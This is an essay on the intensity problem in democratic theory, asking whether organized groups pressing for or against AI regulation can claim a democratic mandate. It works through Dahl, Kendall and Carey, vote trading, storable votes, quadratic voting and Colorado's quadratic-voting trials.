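# Intense minorities and whether organized concern about AI amounts to a democratic mandate

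## Unequal concern, equal votes and the dispute over AI

An intense minority is a group smaller than half the public whose members care much more about an issue than most other people do. Democratic voting doesn't obviously account for that difference, because each citizen gets one vote however much they care. Political theorists ask whether such a minority should ever get its way over a majority that cares only a little, a question they call the intensity problem. Americans have fought over it on guns and immigration. It now comes up over artificial intelligence, where some organized groups want to slow the technology down or regulate it strictly, other organized groups want few restrictions, and most people belong to neither camp.

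### Four people after dinner

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, reduced the puzzle to two married couples drinking coffee and choosing between bridge, the movies, chamber music on the radio, and just chatting. Mr. and Mrs. Jones and Mrs. Smith each have a preference but don't much mind. Mr. Smith minds enormously, because he is too tired for cards or an outing and has had chamber music on all afternoon while he worked. If the group does anything except chat, he will go along grudgingly.

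Suppose the other three would all mildly like to see a film. A show of hands gives the film three votes and conversation one. But if each mild preference counts as 1 and Mr. Smith's counts as 10 (the numbers are arbitrary), conversation wins 10 to 3. If the other three each want something different, a show of hands produces a four-way tie, but Mr. Smith's choice still wins when preferences are weighted by strength.

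Kendall and Carey reported that some theorists found it easy to side with Mr. Smith, because letting him have his way is fairer and less likely to start a quarrel. Kendall and Carey were less comfortable with this answer and did not accept that a strong preference should win just because it is strong. They were trying to reproduce the reasoning of the political scientist Robert Dahl, who had raised the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956, expanded edition 2006).

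Strength of feeling is easier to judge in the living room than in a country, because the other three know Mr. Smith and can see that he is tired. Millions of strangers can't check each other's claims this way, and anyone who learns that a single 10 outweighs three 1s has a good reason to report a 10.

Weighing doesn't always help the minority, either. With eleven mild film-goers in the room, Mr. Smith loses on both methods. More generally, suppose a minority makes up a share m of the public, and everyone else is on the other side and cares one unit each. The minority then wins the weighing only if its members care more than (1 − m)/m times as much as the others. For a minority of 40 percent that threshold is one and a half times, which is easy to imagine. It rises to nine times for 10 percent and ninety-nine times for 1 percent. With a ratio that high, the result depends heavily on whether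 anyone can measure it, or whether it even makes sense to put different people's feelings on one scale.

### Direction, intensity and salience

Direction is the side a person takes on a question, regardless of how much they care. Intensity is how much a person cares about getting one outcome rather than another, tested by what they would give up to get it. Salience is how high an issue ranks among all those a person has in mind, for instance when voting.

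A voter might think that companies should need a government licence to build the most powerful AI systems, but feel only mildly about it. A pollster who asks which side she is on will count her as a supporter of strict rules. Yet she wouldn't give up a Saturday to march for them, or pay a few dollars more a month for software from a licensed company. In the voting booth she thinks about her rent, her mother's health insurance and the local schools, not AI. Campaigners for strict rules can truthfully include her in a majority, even though a candidate who opposes those rules can reasonably expect to lose nothing by opposing them.

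Political scientists have a standard way of writing this down, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, uses it to pin down what it means for an issue to be important to someone. A voter likes a candidate less the further the candidate stands from the voter's own position, and the distance on each issue counts in proportion to the weight that the voter gives that issue:

U = a + B(b₁|S₁ − Q₁| + b₂|S₂ − Q₂| + …) + u

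U is how well the voter likes the candidate. S₁ is the voter's position on the first issue, Q₁ is the candidate's position on it, and b₁ is the weight. B is negative, so distance hurts the candidate. The term a is a starting level, and u covers everything else, such as charm. For each voter the weights add up to 1. (Some versions square the distances.)

Suppose the voter above considers just two issues, AI and the cost of living, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Candidate A agrees with her on AI but is 2 points away on the cost of living. Candidate B agrees with her on the cost of living but is 8 points away on AI. If she gives AI a weight of 0.05 and the cost of living 0.95, the weighted distance is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 for A and 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 for B. She therefore votes for B, despite the 8-point gap on AI. She switches to A only if her weight on AI rises above 0.2.

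The formula represents direction through S and salience through b. It leaves out intensity, because each person's weights add up to 1. A man who hardly cares about politics and a campaigner who would go to jail over AI might both put half their weight on AI, and nobody could tell them apart by their weights. Someone can also care a great deal about AI and still rank it fourth, behind three things they care about even more.

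Pollsters often try to measure intensity by asking people whether they agree strongly or mildly. Kendall and Carey doubted that the answers measure intensity in a way that is useful to a political system. One reason for doubt is that people can say "strongly" without giving anything up, which is why the definition above is based on what a person would give up.

Scholars use the word "salience" in several senses, which can cause confusion. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research to general readers, calls an issue "personally important" when it matters to an individual and "salient" when many people have started to attach more importance to it. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* distinguishes salience for the individual from "contextual" salience, the attention an issue gets from important actors in the political system. Senators, company heads and newspapers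 can talk about AI every day while few voters rank it near the top, so it's easy to mistake the attention AI gets for evidence that voters consider it a priority.

Wlezien also warns against treating "important" and "a problem" as the same thing. An issue is a problem for people who aren't getting what they want on it. An engineer who wants no new AI rules and lives in a country that has passed none may care enormously about the issue but have nothing to complain about. If a pollster asks him to name the most important problem facing the country, he will probably name something else.

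### What it takes to have a mandate

A mandate is authority to carry out a particular policy, which somebody claims on the ground that the public has chosen that policy. Much of the writing on the subject is about American presidents, who have claimed mandates for more than 150 years. Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, broke the presidential version into four steps:

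1. The election gives the winner legal authority.
2. The result reveals which candidate the largest number of voters put first.
3. The result also reveals that a clear majority preferred the winner because of the winner's policies, and wants the winner to pursue them.
4. So when the president and Congress disagree about policy, the president's policies ought to prevail.

Dahl did not dispute the claims about legal authority and first preferences. The problem is the claim about voters' reasons, because a ballot does not record them. People vote for a candidate because they can't stand the other one, or because they like one promise out of twenty. If the claim about reasons is false, the conclusion about Congress does not follow.

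Stanley Kelley, a political scientist whose work Dahl drew on heavily, thought that surveys could fill the gap, because interviewers can ask voters why they chose as they did. Dahl granted that this might work in principle. In practice, politicians claim their mandates straight after the election, and careful analysis of the surveys comes much later, when everyone has already decided what the election meant. The analysis also tended not to support the politicians' claims. Kelley studied Lyndon Johnson's landslide of 1964 and Richard Nixon's of 1972, and found large majorities for some of the winners' major policies among the people who cared about those issues. But only a minority of respondents had named any one of those policies as a reason to like the winner or his party. Like the licensing voter, people agreed with a policy but voted for other reasons.

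Politicians have claimed mandates anyway. John F. Kennedy, who won very narrowly in 1960, maintained that a margin of a single vote would still be a mandate. Conley argues in *Presidential Mandates* that a mandate claim is more than a statement of fact about what voters prefer, and that presidents make one only when they can mobilize voters and members of Congress behind a major change of policy. That seems right about how politicians behave, but it doesn't make their claims about the public true.

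In Dahl's view, the winner of a presidential election gains the right and the opportunity to try to get his or her policies adopted by constitutional means. Members of Congress, including those who intend to vote against the president, gain the same from their own elections.

### Being heard, setting the agenda and prevailing

If winning a national election gives a president no more than that, a group that has won no election needs to be careful about what it claims. It might claim a right to be heard, meaning that people in power must listen and perhaps answer; a right to have its issue put on the agenda, meaning that they must debate it; or a right to prevail, meaning that they must do what it asks.

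British petitions show the difference. Under the rules in the UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*, a British citizen or UK resident can start a petition on the official website, and others can sign it once each. At 10,000 signatures the government responds. At 100,000 a committee of MPs considers the petition for a debate, and Parliament almost always holds one, though the committee may decline if MPs have debated the issue recently or will do so soon. Under these rules, no number of signatures turns a petition into law. Counting signatures is a tolerable way to choose topics for debate, but it would be a terrible way to legislate, because 100,000 people are a tiny fraction of the country and nobody subtracts the people who would have signed against.

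Claims to be heard, to a place on the agenda and to prevail need different support. One person has as good a right to be heard as a million do. When people feel strongly enough about an issue to give up time or money, that is decent evidence that it deserves a place on the agenda, even if they turn out to be wrong. A right to prevail needs more support. A mandate would be one ground for it, if most people had actually chosen the policy. A group can also argue that the majority is violating its rights, or that the group is correct about a danger everyone else has missed. Either argument may be good, but a group that relies on it isn't speaking for the public and shouldn't claim to.

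People often confuse these claims. Protesters who ask for a hearing carry signs about what "the people" demand. A committee that helps a friendly candidate win may then treat the result as the voters' verdict on its own issue, although voters had many other issues to consider.

### Who is pressing, and two ways to describe them

Groups such as PauseAI want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, while others ask for strict rules instead. Current and former employees of AI companies sign open letters about the risks of the technology they work on. Residents organize against data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, often because of water, electricity bills or noise rather than anything the AI does.

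Super PACs are United States political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Scripps News reports that one of them, Leading the Future, has spent money on congressional races ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, and that its donors include the president of OpenAI and two of the largest investors in AI companies. Public First Action, which Scripps News also describes as a super PAC, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Half of its donations have come from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude chatbot.

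Both sides have money from AI companies. The people who want restrictions aren't a single movement, either. A resident who would be happy to have the data center built in the next county has no particular reason to want a pause, and supporters of a pause may not care where data centers are built.

Kendall and Carey described politics as a contest in which people who want change and people who resist it both appeal to a "jury" of people the issue doesn't affect. The AI dispute looks much like that, except that many campaigners insist no such jury exists, because AI will affect everybody.

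On one view, campaigners about AI say publicly what most people already think. Surveys give this some support, at least on the direction of opinion. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from around the world and found that people in the United States and Britain tended to be more concerned than optimistic about AI, and that support for regulating it outweighed opposition. Most people have jobs and families and will never go to a march about anything, so the argument goes that someone has to march and write letters for them, especially when companies can afford to make their own case.

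The rival description is that the campaigners are a small, well-funded faction with more visibility than support. Money and friendly press coverage can make a handful of committed people look like a movement. A person who tells a pollster that AI needs rules hasn't asked for a pause, and may never have heard of the group that claims to speak for her. Dreksler and colleagues found that many people held mixed or inconsistent views, and that they trusted neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI well on their own. If the campaigners got their way, people who never agreed to it would be among those harmed, perhaps by slower medical research or by jobs that are never created.

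Critics of the industry make much the same complaint about pro-industry spending. Saurav Ghosh of the nonpartisan Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that it came from "a really small group of people that wants to make a very big splash".

"Faction" is a stronger word than "small group", though. James Madison, who gave the term its place in American political thought, meant a group whose members share a passion or interest adverse to the rights of others or to the common good, and he thought a majority could be a faction too. A group isn't a faction in his sense just because it has few members and rich donors. Someone who calls it one has to show how its aims would harm other people.

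The two descriptions also clash less than they seem to. The claim that campaigners voice a common view is about the direction of their opinion, while the claim that they look bigger than they are is about amplification, the political weight that money, media access or organization can give a group beyond its numbers and effort. Campaigners could easily be few, with generous donors, and still be on the same side as most of the public. They would then have a fair claim to a place on the agenda, but they would still need a separate argument for a pause, because somebody who favours "regulation" might have in mind a pause, a licensing scheme or a warning label on chatbots.

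## Dahl's intensity problem and the replies to it

Dahl gave a chapter of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* to equality, diversity and intensity, and asked which distributions of opinion a democracy can cope with. Citizens' views on a policy can be placed along a line from strongly for to strongly against. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a page of graduate students' notes on the book, reports that he thought democracy works when most citizens cluster around one point on that line, because a majority can then accept the resulting policy. It doesn't work when two equal groups stand far apart and both feel strongly, as in the American Civil War. He also examined at length the case in which most people barely care and a minority cares a great deal.

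### A hundred citizens

Suppose 100 citizens vote on policy A. Sixty of them will lose 1 unit each if A passes, and the other forty will lose 3 units each if it fails, where a unit measures how much an outcome bothers someone. A fails by 60 votes to 40, and the forty lose 120 units in total. If A had passed, the sixty would have lost 60. Anyone who wants the smallest total loss should therefore favour A, even though a majority votes against it.

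Changing the numbers shows how unusual this conflict is:

| Case | Against A | For A | Vote | Total loss if A passes | Total loss if A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mild | 60 lose 1 each | 40 lose 1 each | A fails | 60 | 40 |
| Intense majority | 60 lose 3 each | 40 lose 1 each | A fails | 180 | 40 |
| Intense minority | 60 lose 1 each | 40 lose 3 each | A fails | 60 | 120 |
| Small intense minority | 90 lose 1 each | 10 lose 3 each | A fails | 90 | 30 |
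| Two intense camps | 50 lose 3 each | 50 lose 3 each | Tie | 150 | 150 |

A majority vote picks the outcome that does more harm overall only when there is a large enough intense minority. In other cases, counting votes equally and weighing them by intensity favor the same outcome, which is why a mild majority facing an intense minority is the hard case for democratic theory.

The case with two intense camps is easy for theorists, because counting votes and weighing them by intensity both produce a tie, but it is terrible for the people living in it. One camp must still lose 150 units, and a single voter changing her mind shifts that whole loss from one half of the country to the other. Hardly anyone is neutral enough to broker a compromise, and each camp is big enough to think it could win a fight. A better voting rule wouldn't fix this, because neither camp can bear to lose.

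### Why Dahl thought no rule would help

Dahl examined two institutions that are supposed to protect intense minorities from indifferent majorities, the Senate and judicial review, and rejected both as solutions. Americans often credit their constitution with providing this protection, but according to Wikisum, Dahl concluded that "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules."

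The Senate gives every state two seats, whatever its population, so people in small states get extra weight even if they care no more than anyone else. Suppose the sixty mild citizens all live in one large state and the forty intense ones live in four small states of ten people each. The small states win in the Senate, four to one. If the forty instead live in a single state and the sixty are spread over three states of twenty, the forty lose, three to one, and hold only a quarter of the seats despite being 40 percent of the people. The outcome changes with where people live, even though their feelings stay the same.

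Judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws, isn't tied to strength of feeling either. A judge has to decide whether a law violates the constitution, and people can care desperately about things no constitution mentions. Courts may also be reluctant to hold out against a determined majority for long. Vermeule, in *The Force of Majority Rule*, cites a 1957 study by Dahl in support of the view that the Supreme Court rarely strays far from dominant opinion on great national questions, since elected presidents choose the justices and elected senators confirm them. (A later study that Vermeule cites found the same pattern from 1956 to 1981, but not from 1981 to 1989.)

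But that last argument is weaker than it looks in the hard case. Vermeule limits the claim to questions on which a majority has a clear and sustained preference. He allows that institutions can protect a minority when most people aren't paying attention. A court might therefore defy a mild majority for years. The better objection is that nothing makes courts do this for the minorities that care most.

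Requiring a larger majority doesn't work either. If A needs two-thirds of the votes, the forty citizens who intensely want it are even further from getting it. A supermajority rule helps minorities that like things as they are, even those that hardly care, and hurts intense minorities that want change.

Each of these rules relies on something officials can observe, such as where people live or what a constitution lists, and each fails because strength of feeling doesn't reliably correlate with it. This is a good argument against these rules, but it doesn't prove that every rule would fail, because a rule could be based on asking people directly how much they care. Dahl's sweeping conclusion depends on whether anyone could compare the answers or trust them.

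### Consensus and bargaining

Many intense minorities do all right, so if the constitution doesn't protect them, something else must. Dahl's main answer was that most Americans, including their representatives, share basic values, so by the time a policy comes up for a decision, people have mostly dropped the options a large group would find unbearable. This may well explain why the hard case doesn't arise more often, but it doesn't help when one does arise, because by then the consensus has already failed.

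The rest of Dahl's answer relied on bargaining between organized groups. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, explains that Dahl saw American government as "minorities rule" rather than rule by a majority or a single minority. Leaders compete for office, so they have to take account of many different minorities. Organized groups negotiate with each other all the time, while most citizens take little notice. Nobody has to measure intensity for this to work, because people who care a lot organize and join the negotiations, while those who don't care don't take part.

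Dahl claimed that any active and legitimate group would very probably make itself heard effectively at some stage of a decision. Under this claim, a group can expect only a hearing. The claim doesn't cover people who care deeply but are too poor or scattered to organize, and it leaves open who decides which groups are legitimate. Critics accused Dahl of excusing elite rule and public apathy. He replied that he was describing how such systems work, not praising them, but Krouse found the critics substantially right because Dahl's description of the American system contained implicit approval of it.

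Krouse also notes that Dahl, in his early work, thought support for democratic norms was strongest among the politically active minority and weakest among the inactive majority. On this account, democracy survived because its outnumbered supporters cared more than the many people with authoritarian leanings. If that's true, democracy itself depends on an intense minority prevailing over a mild majority. The account is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a consensus among most citizens protects democracy.

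### Whose units?

The total-loss calculation for the hundred citizens adds up the losses of the sixty and of the forty, then compares the two sums as if everyone used the same units. If a unit for each of the forty is instead worth k units for each of the sixty, the loss is 120k if A fails and 60 if A passes, so A should pass only if k is greater than ½. If k is ⅓, for example, the loss if A fails is 40, and A should fail.

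How much people would pay doesn't settle the value of k, because a dollar can matter less to someone richer. Suppose each of the sixty would pay $100 to stop A and each of the forty would pay $300 to get it. The totals are $6,000 and $12,000, so by this measure A should pass. But if the forty are three times as rich, and an extra dollar matters a third as much to them, then $300 means no more to them than $100 means to the others. Adjusted for this, the forty's total is $4,000, which is less than the sixty's $6,000, so A should fail.

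Another approach is to give everybody the same scale by setting the gap between each person's best and worst outcomes to 1. With only two possible outcomes, everybody's preference then counts equally, so the totals are 60 and 40, and the calculation is the same as counting votes.

Some theorists conclude that comparing different people's feelings makes no sense. They argue that nobody can observe how strongly another person feels, so any comparison is a value judgment presented as a measurement. Lagerspetz (2013), in *Intensity comparisons, the Borda rule and democratic theory*, traces this position to a 1932 critique by the economist Lionel Robbins. It seems too strong, since nearly everyone would agree that a family losing its home loses more than a neighbour whose view is blocked. Lagerspetz points out that welfare agencies routinely make such comparisons, though not from citizens' votes.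 People can make rough comparisons between lives they understand, but they can't look at a hundred strangers and tell whether the ratio of intensity is 3 to 1 or 1.4 to 1. In the example, that difference reverses the answer, since the forty need a ratio above 1.5.

"Intensity" is also ambiguous, which makes it even harder to measure. Morriss (1971), in *Rae and Taylor's Measure of Intensity*, complained that political scientists had discussed social divisions and stability mostly by intuition. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor had tried to do better in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970), which included examples from Dahl's chapter. Anyone measuring intensity has to decide whether it means how much a person stands to lose or how extreme her position is. The two can differ, since a person can hold an extreme view that she rarely thinks about, or care desperately about a choice between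 two moderate proposals.

Intensity could also mean how heated a whole dispute is, measured by the average amount at stake per citizen. The case with the intense majority scores 2.2 and the case with the intense minority scores 1.8, so the dispute that creates Dahl's problem counts as the calmer of the two. The average is a reasonable measure of heat, but it doesn't help here because the problem comes from how strong feelings divide between the two sides.

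### Counting heads anyway

Henry Mayo's *Introduction to Democratic Theory* (1960) argues, roughly, that democracies should just count heads and accept the occasional bad result. In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote, Mayo asked whether it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm bare majority to overrule a passionate minority of just under half. He wrote that "in such artificial terms" it would, but he thought the situation wouldn't actually arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities.

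If the hundred citizens hold ten votes that each split 60 to 40, and the same forty people are on the losing side each time, those forty lose all ten and the other sixty never lose. If the losing forty change from vote to vote so that everyone shares the defeats equally, each citizen loses four votes and wins six, which people can put up with. Political scientists had a similar theory, summarized by Morriss, that regimes are less stable when a society's divisions reinforce one another and more stable when they cut across one another.

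Having different people lose each vote makes the outcome fairer but not necessarily better. Suppose that in each of the ten votes the forty stand to lose 3 units each and the sixty only 1. Under head counting, each citizen loses four times at 3 units a time, for a total of 12. If the intense minority won every vote instead, each citizen would lose six times at 1 unit a time, for a total of 6. All hundred would be better off by their own measure, so the result doesn't depend on comparing one person's units with another's. Mayo's defence therefore shows that a minority with changing membership has less reason to feel oppressed, but not that counting heads gives people what they want.

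Carey returns to the same question without Kendall in *Majority Rule Revisited* (1972). He imagines five shipwrecked men on a raft in the Atlantic, with food and water for five days. They have to sail either north or south to have a good chance of rescue. He removes every difference that might justify unequal votes, so the men are the same age, know the same facts and want the same thing, and nobody has spare food to use as a bribe. He argues that majority rule is fair on this raft because the decision will benefit or harm them all equally.

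Real decisions never affect everyone equally, which Carey calls "the law of differential impact". He compares politics to shoes that pinch different people in different places. In a letter that Kendall and Carey quote, Madison told Jefferson that the majority's opinion would be the safest guide if all citizens had the same interests and feelings, but that no society is like that. Carey therefore wanted general elections to settle as little policy as possible, and decisions to be left to the people they affect more or less equally.

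Carey's argument is about how much a decision affects people, not how much they care about it. Someone can lose a pension through a law he has never heard of, or be furious about a law that will never affect him. Impact is probably the better ground for a claim to extra influence, and in *Democracy and Proportionality*, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey develop the idea that power should be proportional to people's stakes. But somebody has to decide who is affected and by how much, and Carey admits this is extremely difficult when a group claims that all of society owes it something. One good reason to give everyone the same vote is that nobody then gets to decide how much each person is affected.

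Lagerspetz reports that the political scientist Thomas Schwartz defended equal votes on similar grounds. In Schwartz's view, voting exists to spread power widely and limit its abuse, not to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and favouring intense people means favouring those who are "bigoted, greedy, meddlesome, etc." That description is unfair to people with real grievances, but he's right that we can't tell from strong feeling alone which kind of person is complaining.

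### Keeping the losers' cooperation

Dahl wrote that a person who normally accepts majority rule might find it intolerable when a bare majority cares slightly and a minority almost as large cares very much. Kendall and Carey noted that both Dahl and Mayo gave up on deciding by numbers alone in this case without offering an ethical reason, and that Dahl appealed instead to stability.

Stability can also count in favour of majority rule. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Vermeule discusses at length, described parliamentary government as an agreement to count heads instead of breaking them. On his view the minority gives way because it knows it's outnumbered and would probably lose a fight, even if it still thinks it's right. But numbers predict the winner of a fight only if both sides would fight equally hard. Forty people who care a lot might well beat sixty who would rather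 stay home. If votes are a substitute for force, then a majority that ignores intensity is likely to misjudge its strength. However, this reasoning rewards people for being dangerous and gives nothing to a peaceful minority that feels just as strongly.

Kendall and Carey offered a gentler reply, arguing that intensity matters because it affects how losers will behave. In their view, a government needs cooperation from people who have lost, and one that wins less of it than it could will be unstable and defeat its own purposes. They thought a good political system can help each side correctly anticipate how the other will react.

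This also explains why they distrusted polls that ask how strongly people agree. A legislator needs to know whether someone will obey the law, grumble, or refuse to cooperate. In one of their examples, a man with a month's pay in his hand may want more than anything to walk out on his miserable family, but go home anyway because he thinks it's his duty, so his answer on a five-point scale would be a very bad guide to what he does.

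Kendall and Carey didn't expect elections to solve the problem either. They thought voters can't even express their own real preferences through an election, so it's too much to ask them to foresee how their fellow citizens would react. They considered legislators better placed to do this. They quoted the writer James Burnham, who described members of Congress spending their days chatting with constituents, lunching with experts and even having cocktails with lobbyists, and so getting to "feel" the country's competing needs. Legislators learn about these needs through personal contact, much as people in the after-dinner living room can see that Mr. Smith is tired.

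Relying on legislators to anticipate reactions has two problems. Legislators meet the people who can get an appointment, so they will anticipate those people's reactions much better than other people's. And anyone who would cooperate whatever happens, like the dutiful husband, gives them no reason to make concessions, however much he minds.

Kendall and Carey's treatment of the Civil War shows how serious this is. They gave the American system "an A+" for anticipation because Senator John C. Calhoun, the leading defender of slavery, had warned in 1850 that agitation over slavery would end in disunion. He was right, and the system did carry the warning. But civil war followed anyway, so the standard is a low one. It also includes the feelings of slaveholders, who had a spokesman in the Senate, but leaves out those of enslaved people, who had far more at stake and no vote.

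### Why people would exaggerate

Suppose feelings could be compared, and someone asked the hundred citizens to write down how much they would lose under each outcome, promising to choose the outcome with the smaller total. Honest answers would total 60 if A passes and 120 if it fails, so A would pass.

The sixty can change that by each writing 3 instead of 1, which raises their total to 180, and A fails. The forty can respond by writing 5, which brings their total to 200. If the form allows any number up to 10, this continues until everyone has written 10. The totals are then 600 and 400, so A fails, just as it did on a show of hands. With no limit, the numbers could keep rising indefinitely.

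Ordinary people have a reason to exaggerate. A citizen's number counts only towards the side she prefers, so writing the maximum can help her and can never hurt her, whatever the others do. If only some people exaggerate, the honest ones lose influence to those who do, which gives them a reason to exaggerate too.

The same incentive exists when decision-makers judge intensity by behaviour rather than by numbers on a form. If legislators give way to groups that seem likely to make trouble, a group has reason to talk as though any defeat would be unbearable. It may also have reason to make its members feel that way, by keeping them angry and telling them that compromise is betrayal. Their intensity is then sincere, even though the prospect of winning concessions helped to create it.

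People would be less tempted to exaggerate how strongly they feel about an issue if they had to give something up to do so, such as an evening, a day's pay or influence on another issue. Quadratic voting is an attempt to build that sacrifice into the ballot by requiring voters to give up more for each extra vote on an issue than for the one before.

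## Voting rules and bargains that let strength of feeling count

Legislators already trade influence on one issue for influence on another by trading votes, which Americans call logrolling. A member supports a bill he slightly dislikes, and in return a colleague supports the bill he really wants. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, argued that some logrolling is ethically defensible because it lets strength of feeling count. They pointed out that trading changes the result only when the minority cares more than the majority does, because otherwise the minority won't sacrifice enough on other issues to win anybody over.

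### Trading votes

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal sit on a committee. Ann's bill would benefit her by 5 units and harm Bob and Cal by 1 unit each. Bob's bill would benefit him by 5 and harm Ann and Cal by 1 each. If the committee votes on the bills separately, both fail by two to one. So Ann and Bob agree to support each other's bills, and both pass. Ann and Bob each gain 4 units overall, while Cal, who had no part in the deal, loses 2.

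Cal may also gain from trading if he can make similar deals on other bills. If each pair of members makes one such deal, each member gains 4 units from each of their own two deals and loses 2 from the third, for a net gain of 6.

Now suppose each bill takes 3 units from each of the other members instead of 1. Ann and Bob still gain 2 each from their deal, so they make it, but Cal loses 6. If each pair makes one deal, everyone gains 2 twice and loses 6 once, so all three end up 2 units worse off than if nobody had traded. In general, a deal benefits the two people who make it whenever a bill takes less than 5 units from each of the other members, but the three deals together leave everyone better off only when it takes less than 2.5.

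Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, describe a similar example that the political scientists Riker and Brams published in 1973. Three voters make three trades, each of which benefits the voters who make it, but together the trades leave all three worse off. Refusing to trade doesn't help, because anyone who refuses is still harmed by other people's trades.

Buchanan and Tullock imagined a township of 100 farmers who share the cost of repairing local roads. Only four or five farmers depend on any one road, so separate votes would repair none of them. Trading votes gets the roads repaired, but a bargain needs only 51 farmers, who together pay 51 cents of every dollar spent. They will therefore approve repairs that are worth only 60 cents on the dollar. Every farmer joins some bargains and helps pay for the rest, so the township spends more on repairs than the farmers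 think the repairs are worth.

Vote trading also requires having a vote that someone else needs. Casella and Macé note that a voter who loses on every issue has nothing to offer, so trading doesn't help the permanent minorities that Mayo treated as a possible exception. It hardly works in a referendum either, because there are too many voters to bargain with and the secret ballot keeps them from checking whether others kept their word.

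Selling votes for money would remove the need for a matching favor, but it has worse problems. In one model that Casella and Macé review, nearly everyone sells and a single buyer ends up with a majority of the votes. In another, with a known minority, that minority's chance of winning approaches one half as the electorate grows, whether it makes up 1 percent of voters or 40 percent.

### Saving votes

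A voter can save her votes for later decisions instead of trading them with someone else. Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, proposed this for committees that meet regularly, such as the Governing Council of the European Central Bank. Each member gets one vote per meeting and can either use it or save it.

In a committee of two that meets twice, ordinary voting leaves every disagreement to a coin toss. With storable votes, a member who doesn't care much about the first decision can abstain, let her colleague decide, and outvote him two to one at the second meeting. If she values the two meetings equally, she does best to vote at the first only when the issue matters to her at least as much as an average one. If intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Casella's formula implies that each member's expected gain over tossing a coin for every decision is an eighth larger than under ordinary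 voting.

Casella proved that two voters always gain on average from storable votes. She found counterexamples with more voters, but her analysis suggested that gains are likely if the committee is large enough, meets often enough or isn't too polarized. In her three-voter example, storable votes also did better than vote trading. When two members trade votes, each controls one decision and the third member has no say in either, whereas when a member saves a vote, both of the others gain influence.

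The best strategy is hard to work out in larger committees, but people may not need to find it. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that laboratory participants did not use the theoretically correct strategy but did cast more votes when they cared more. That was enough to produce results close to the theory's predictions.

In a large electorate, people would usually put all their saved votes on one issue. Casella and Macé therefore describe a simpler version in which everyone has a regular vote on each issue and one bonus vote to use on any issue. In the example of the hundred citizens, sixty lose 1 unit each if policy A passes and forty lose 3 each if it fails. If the forty all used their bonus votes for A, they would cast 80 votes and win as long as fewer than 20 of the sixty used theirs against it. But a bonus vote shows only which issue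 a citizen cares about most, not how much more they care about it than the others.

### Paying for votes by the square

Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care by spending credits on votes. Casting v votes takes v² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9 and four take 16. The second vote therefore takes 3 additional credits, the third takes 5 and the fourth takes 7.

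Suppose a citizen values winning at u credits and believes that each extra vote raises her side's chance of winning by p. Her v votes bring an expected benefit of puv and cost v². She should keep buying until the benefit of a little more voting, pu, equals its cost, 2v, which gives:

v = pu/2

Under quadratic voting, a person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, provided everyone sees the same chance that one more vote will change the outcome. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that only a quadratic price reliably makes votes proportional to strength of feeling. As the price gets closer to a flat rate per vote, the person with the strongest feelings ends up deciding the outcome alone. If the price rises much more steeply than the square, everybody buys about one vote, and the result is ordinary majority rule.

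If credits are scaled so that each of the sixty buys one vote, each of the forty buys three votes for 9 credits. The forty cast 120 votes against 60, and A passes. If v votes instead cost v⁴ credits, each of the forty would buy only 1.44 times as many votes as each of the sixty, and they would lose, about 58 votes to 60.

The quadratic price also gives the sixty a reason not to exaggerate, whereas they could write 3 instead of 1 on a form without spending any credits. Each of them values an extra vote at 2 credits, so buying three votes instead of one would bring 4 credits of extra benefit but cost 8 more credits.

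The forty's victory assumes that all voters act alone, agree on how likely an extra vote is to matter, and value a credit equally. Lalley and Weyl justify the last condition by assuming that society has distributed credits fairly and wants to maximize total benefit measured in credits. This avoids the question of whether a unit of benefit to one person equals a unit to another.

With a fixed budget, quadratic voting measures how much a person cares about one issue compared with her other issues, which is closer to salience than to intensity. Suppose everyone has 100 credits to divide between A and another issue, B. The forty supporters of A each care 3 units about A and 1 about B, while the sixty opponents each care 1 unit about both. The forty cast about 9.5 votes each on A, and the sixty cast about 7.1 each. A fails by 424 votes to 379, even though the forty have twice as much at stake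 on it in total. If the sixty cared 3 units about B, they would spend most of their credits on it and A would pass.

Lalley and Weyl's *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that, even among perfectly rational voters, an extra vote is more likely to change the outcome for some than for others. But under the conditions of their model, the result still approaches the efficient one as the electorate grows, because voters who depart from the typical voting pattern are rare.

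### Trials in Colorado and in a survey

In spring 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills that were competing for limited money. RadicalxChange, a foundation that helped with the trial, reports in *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* that weeks of discussion had produced no clear conclusions and that the poll gave leaders a clear ranking. A year earlier, each member had received 15 votes to cast for 15 bills. In RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, Representative Chris Hansen describes the earlier result as a "big blob" of bills with roughly equal support.

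The leaders evidently found the new ranking useful, but the comparison doesn't establish that the quadratic rule made the difference. Members casting one vote per bill couldn't show which bills they cared about most, so any method that let them concentrate their votes might have produced a clearer ranking.

Colorado's Democratic lawmakers kept using quadratic voting. Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block 'quadratic voting' by legislative Democrats* (2023) reports that each of them got 100 credits to use on the bills. The ballot was anonymous, and according to KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), the public couldn't see the results, which raised questions under the state's open-government law. A Denver court ruled the system illegal in January 2024. Colorado Politics' *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers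 want to spend* (2024) describes the process that replaced it.

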